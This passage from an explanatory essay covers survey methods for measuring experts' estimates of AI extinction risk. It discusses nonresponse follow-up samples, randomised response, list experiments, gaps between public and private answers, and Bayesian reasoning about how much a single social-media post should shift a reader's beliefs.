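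In California, 10.6% of the nurses in the second sample were men, compared with 6.0% of those who had responded at first, but the two groups gave their hospitals the same average rating. So people who don't respond can differ from those who do and still hold the same opinions. They can also seem similar and hold different opinions, so the only way to find out is to ask them.

### When only some of them reply

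A response rate of 91% is unusual. Tom Smith's *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey* (2006) reports that two comparable American surveys got answers from only 40% of their second samples. The General Social Survey did somewhat better. After about ten weeks, its interviewers dropped a random half of the roughly 2,170 households they were still trying to interview and concentrated on the rest. The people they interviewed late were more likely to have a degree, earn a high income and prefer the Democrats.

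The table shows what could happen if about 40 of the 100 silent experts replied.

| Who replies | Reply rates at 1%, 5%, 20%, 60% | Combined mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% in each group | 8.2% | 1.1 points |
| A typical 40 | 40% in each group | 8.2% | 1.8 points |
| More of the worried | 30%, 40%, 60%, 80% | 11.6% | 2.4 points |
| More of the unworried | 45%, 40%, 25%, 15% | 6.0% | 1.3 points |

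The replies, though uneven, give a far better estimate than the posts' 24.1%. The standard errors measure only chance variation in who was picked, so the last row looks more precise than the second even though it is about two points too low. It is too low because the experts with the most unusual answers are mostly missing.

Weighting the replies by group, as in *Doubly robust integration of nonprobability and probability survey data* (2025), would correct for academics replying more often than industry researchers, but not for worried academics replying more often than calm ones.

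It is therefore usually better to work hard to get answers from a small sample than to email a large one. *The Hidden 25 Percent*, a report on the 1980 General Social Survey, gives an example in which a quarter of the sample doesn't respond, so the true share giving a particular answer could be anywhere between 37.5% and 62.5%. Herbert Smith notes that organisers tend to spend everything on the largest possible first sample, which is one reason two-phase surveys, which follow up some of the people who didn't respond, are rare. Another reason is that people who refused once may well refuse again.

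For p(doom), the second questionnaire could be a single question with a generous payment. It should let people answer that they don't have a number, so that nobody has to invent one.

### Getting candid answers

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that people distort an answer only if four conditions hold: they have somebody in mind, such as an employer; they think that person could learn their answer; they think that person prefers a different answer; and they expect to suffer in some way if they don't give it. An anonymous form removes the second condition, provided people believe it is anonymous. They may doubt that if the form also asks for their employer, field and seniority, since these could identify someone at a small company.

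Anonymity also makes it harder to follow up with people who haven't replied. Researchers can get around this by having one organisation record who has finished and another receive the answers.

Two other methods hide each person's answer even from the researchers. In *Randomized Response* (1965), Stanley Warner proposed giving each person a spinner. Suppose the spinner points to "I put the risk at 20% or more" with probability *p* = 0.75, and to "I put the risk below 20%" the rest of the time. The expert spins in private and says only "yes" or "no", depending on whether the statement is true of them. The researcher never learns which statement it was.

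In a large profession with the same mix of beliefs as the invented population, 20% of experts put the risk at 20% or more. The share who say "yes" will be about 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.25, or 35%. The researcher can work backwards from that with Warner's formula:

share with the belief = (share saying yes − (1 − *p*)) / (2*p* − 1) = (0.35 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 20%.

Only 43% of the people who say "yes" actually hold the belief, so nobody gives themselves away by saying it.

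This method is less precise than a direct question that everyone answers honestly. With 400 people, its estimate has a standard error of 4.8 points, compared with 2.0 for the direct question. Matching that precision would take nearly six times as many people. For the rarer belief that the risk is 60%, which 5% of the experts hold, it would take about 17 times as many.

Randomised response is worth its larger standard error only if enough people would lie when asked directly. If a quarter of the worried experts denied their view, a direct question would find on average that 15% were worried, when the true figure was 20%. With 400 people, the two methods would then be about equally accurate. With 4,000, randomised response would be much better, because its standard error would fall to 1.5 points while the direct question would still be five points too low.

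In a list experiment, researchers give half of the participants four harmless statements, such as "I have reviewed a conference paper this year", and ask how many are true of them, but not which ones. The other half get the same four plus "I put the risk from AI at 20% or more". If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.1, about 20% of participants put the risk that high.

Blair and colleagues calculate that a typical list experiment has 14 times the variance of a direct question, so it would need 28,000 people, more than are on Grace and colleagues' list, to match a direct survey of 2,000. According to the *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), American Political Science Review 114(4)*, a list experiment with 1,000 people gives a better estimate than a direct question only if the direct answers are off by more than 5.6 points. With 2,000 people, the threshold is 3.9 points.

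Blair and colleagues also compared list experiments with direct questions across 30 years of research, and found that reluctance to answer honestly usually shifted the result by less than ten points. The shift varied widely by subject, and averaged about 14 points in surveys where researchers expected people to exaggerate their support for an authoritarian government. Few AI researchers have as much to fear from answering honestly, so a confidential direct question may be good enough.

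*Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013) shows how to make a list experiment's estimate more precise by adding a direct question. A simple version counts everyone who admits to the belief as holding it, and uses the list only to estimate how many of those who deny it hold it too. But this assumes that nobody claims a belief they don't hold, which may be wrong in a community where a high p(doom) shows that someone belongs. List experiments also normally assume that respondents report their counts honestly. *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions* (2020) relaxes that assumption and estimates how often people misreport, but its method requires at least three harmless questions.

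Both methods produce yes-or-no answers, so they are poorly suited to percentages. Warner suggested estimating a distribution by dividing it into classes and using the spinner separately for each. With 400 experts and the four credences in the example, the mean would have a standard error of about 2.8 points, compared with 0.7 for honest direct answers. The estimated share of experts at 60% would be negative about one time in eight. Real credences also don't fall into four groups, and wider classes would hide the difference between 20% and 45%. The spinner and the list are more useful for checking a single threshold, such as whether someone puts the risk at 10% or more.

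### Comparing what the same people say in public and in private

The two-phase estimate above assumed that everybody who posted was honest. If researchers also ask the posters for their private credences, they can separate the reporting shift from the selection effect:

posted mean − everyone's private mean = (posted mean − posters' private mean) + (posters' private mean − everyone's private mean).

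The first bracketed term is the average reporting shift, and the second is the selection effect. If each of the 53 posters had exaggerated their estimate by five points, the posts would average 29.1%. The total error of 20.9 points would then consist of 5.0 points from the reporting shift and 15.9 from selection.

The average difference between people's posted and private estimates can hide shifts in opposite directions. If half of the posters add ten percentage points to please worried friends and the other half subtract ten to reassure employers, the average difference is zero. Researchers therefore need each person's difference. They could ask for only that difference on an anonymous form, because an exact posted number might identify its author.

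People may also change their minds between posting and answering, which researchers can make less likely by asking soon after the post. Others may repeat their old number to be consistent. To reduce this, researchers could ask people what they would say publicly today and what they privately believe, in random order. Executives would be especially interesting to ask, given Jacob Coxon's claim that they sound more frightened in private.

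### How much to learn from one new post

Most people who see a p(doom) on their phone aren't going to run a survey, but they can still ask how likely they were to see that post if experts were mostly worried, and how likely if experts were mostly calm. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update:

new odds = old odds × P(seeing the post if most are worried) / P(seeing the post if most are calm).

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, and a reader thinks it equally likely that 400 or 100 of them are seriously worried about extinction. Each worried researcher has a 1% chance of writing a post that reaches the reader. The chance of seeing at least one such post is 98% if 400 are worried and 63% if 100 are. Seeing one should therefore multiply the reader's odds that 400 are worried by 1.55, raising the probability from 50% to 61%.

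If the reader had instead met one of the 1,000 researchers at random and found that person worried, this would have quadrupled the odds and raised the probability to 80%. The post is weaker evidence because a reader would probably have seen one either way.

What a reader can infer from seeing no calm posts also depends on how likely such posts were to reach them. If each calm researcher has only a 0.01% chance of writing a post that reaches the reader, the chance of seeing none is 94% with 600 calm researchers and 91% with 900. The absence of calm posts is therefore almost no evidence of how many researchers are calm. It would be much stronger evidence if calm researchers posted as readily as worried ones and their posts spread as far.

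How much a warning adds also depends on what its author was already known to believe. Christiano had published a 22% probability of an AI takeover three years before his 2026 warning, so a reader who already knew that shouldn't count him as another worried expert. The warning did add that he saw a meaningful risk of losing control "in the very near term", as Semafor quoted him. That is a reason to revise an estimate of Christiano's timeline, but only a small reason to revise an estimate of how many experts are worried. Similarly, five posts by colleagues who posted because a friend did are weaker evidence than five independent posts.

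A post that contradicts its author's known position usually deserves more attention. Suppose a well-known sceptic announces a p(doom) of 20%. The reader thinks this person had a 2% chance of doing so this year if new evidence was persuading many sceptics, and a 0.2% chance if it wasn't. The announcement makes the odds that many sceptics are changing their minds ten times higher.

But this applies only if the reader was already following that particular sceptic. If there are 500 sceptics with the same chances, a reader who would hear about any convert has a nearly 100% chance of hearing about at least one if many are changing their minds, and a 63% chance if they aren't. The same announcement then multiplies the odds that many are changing their minds by only about 1.6.
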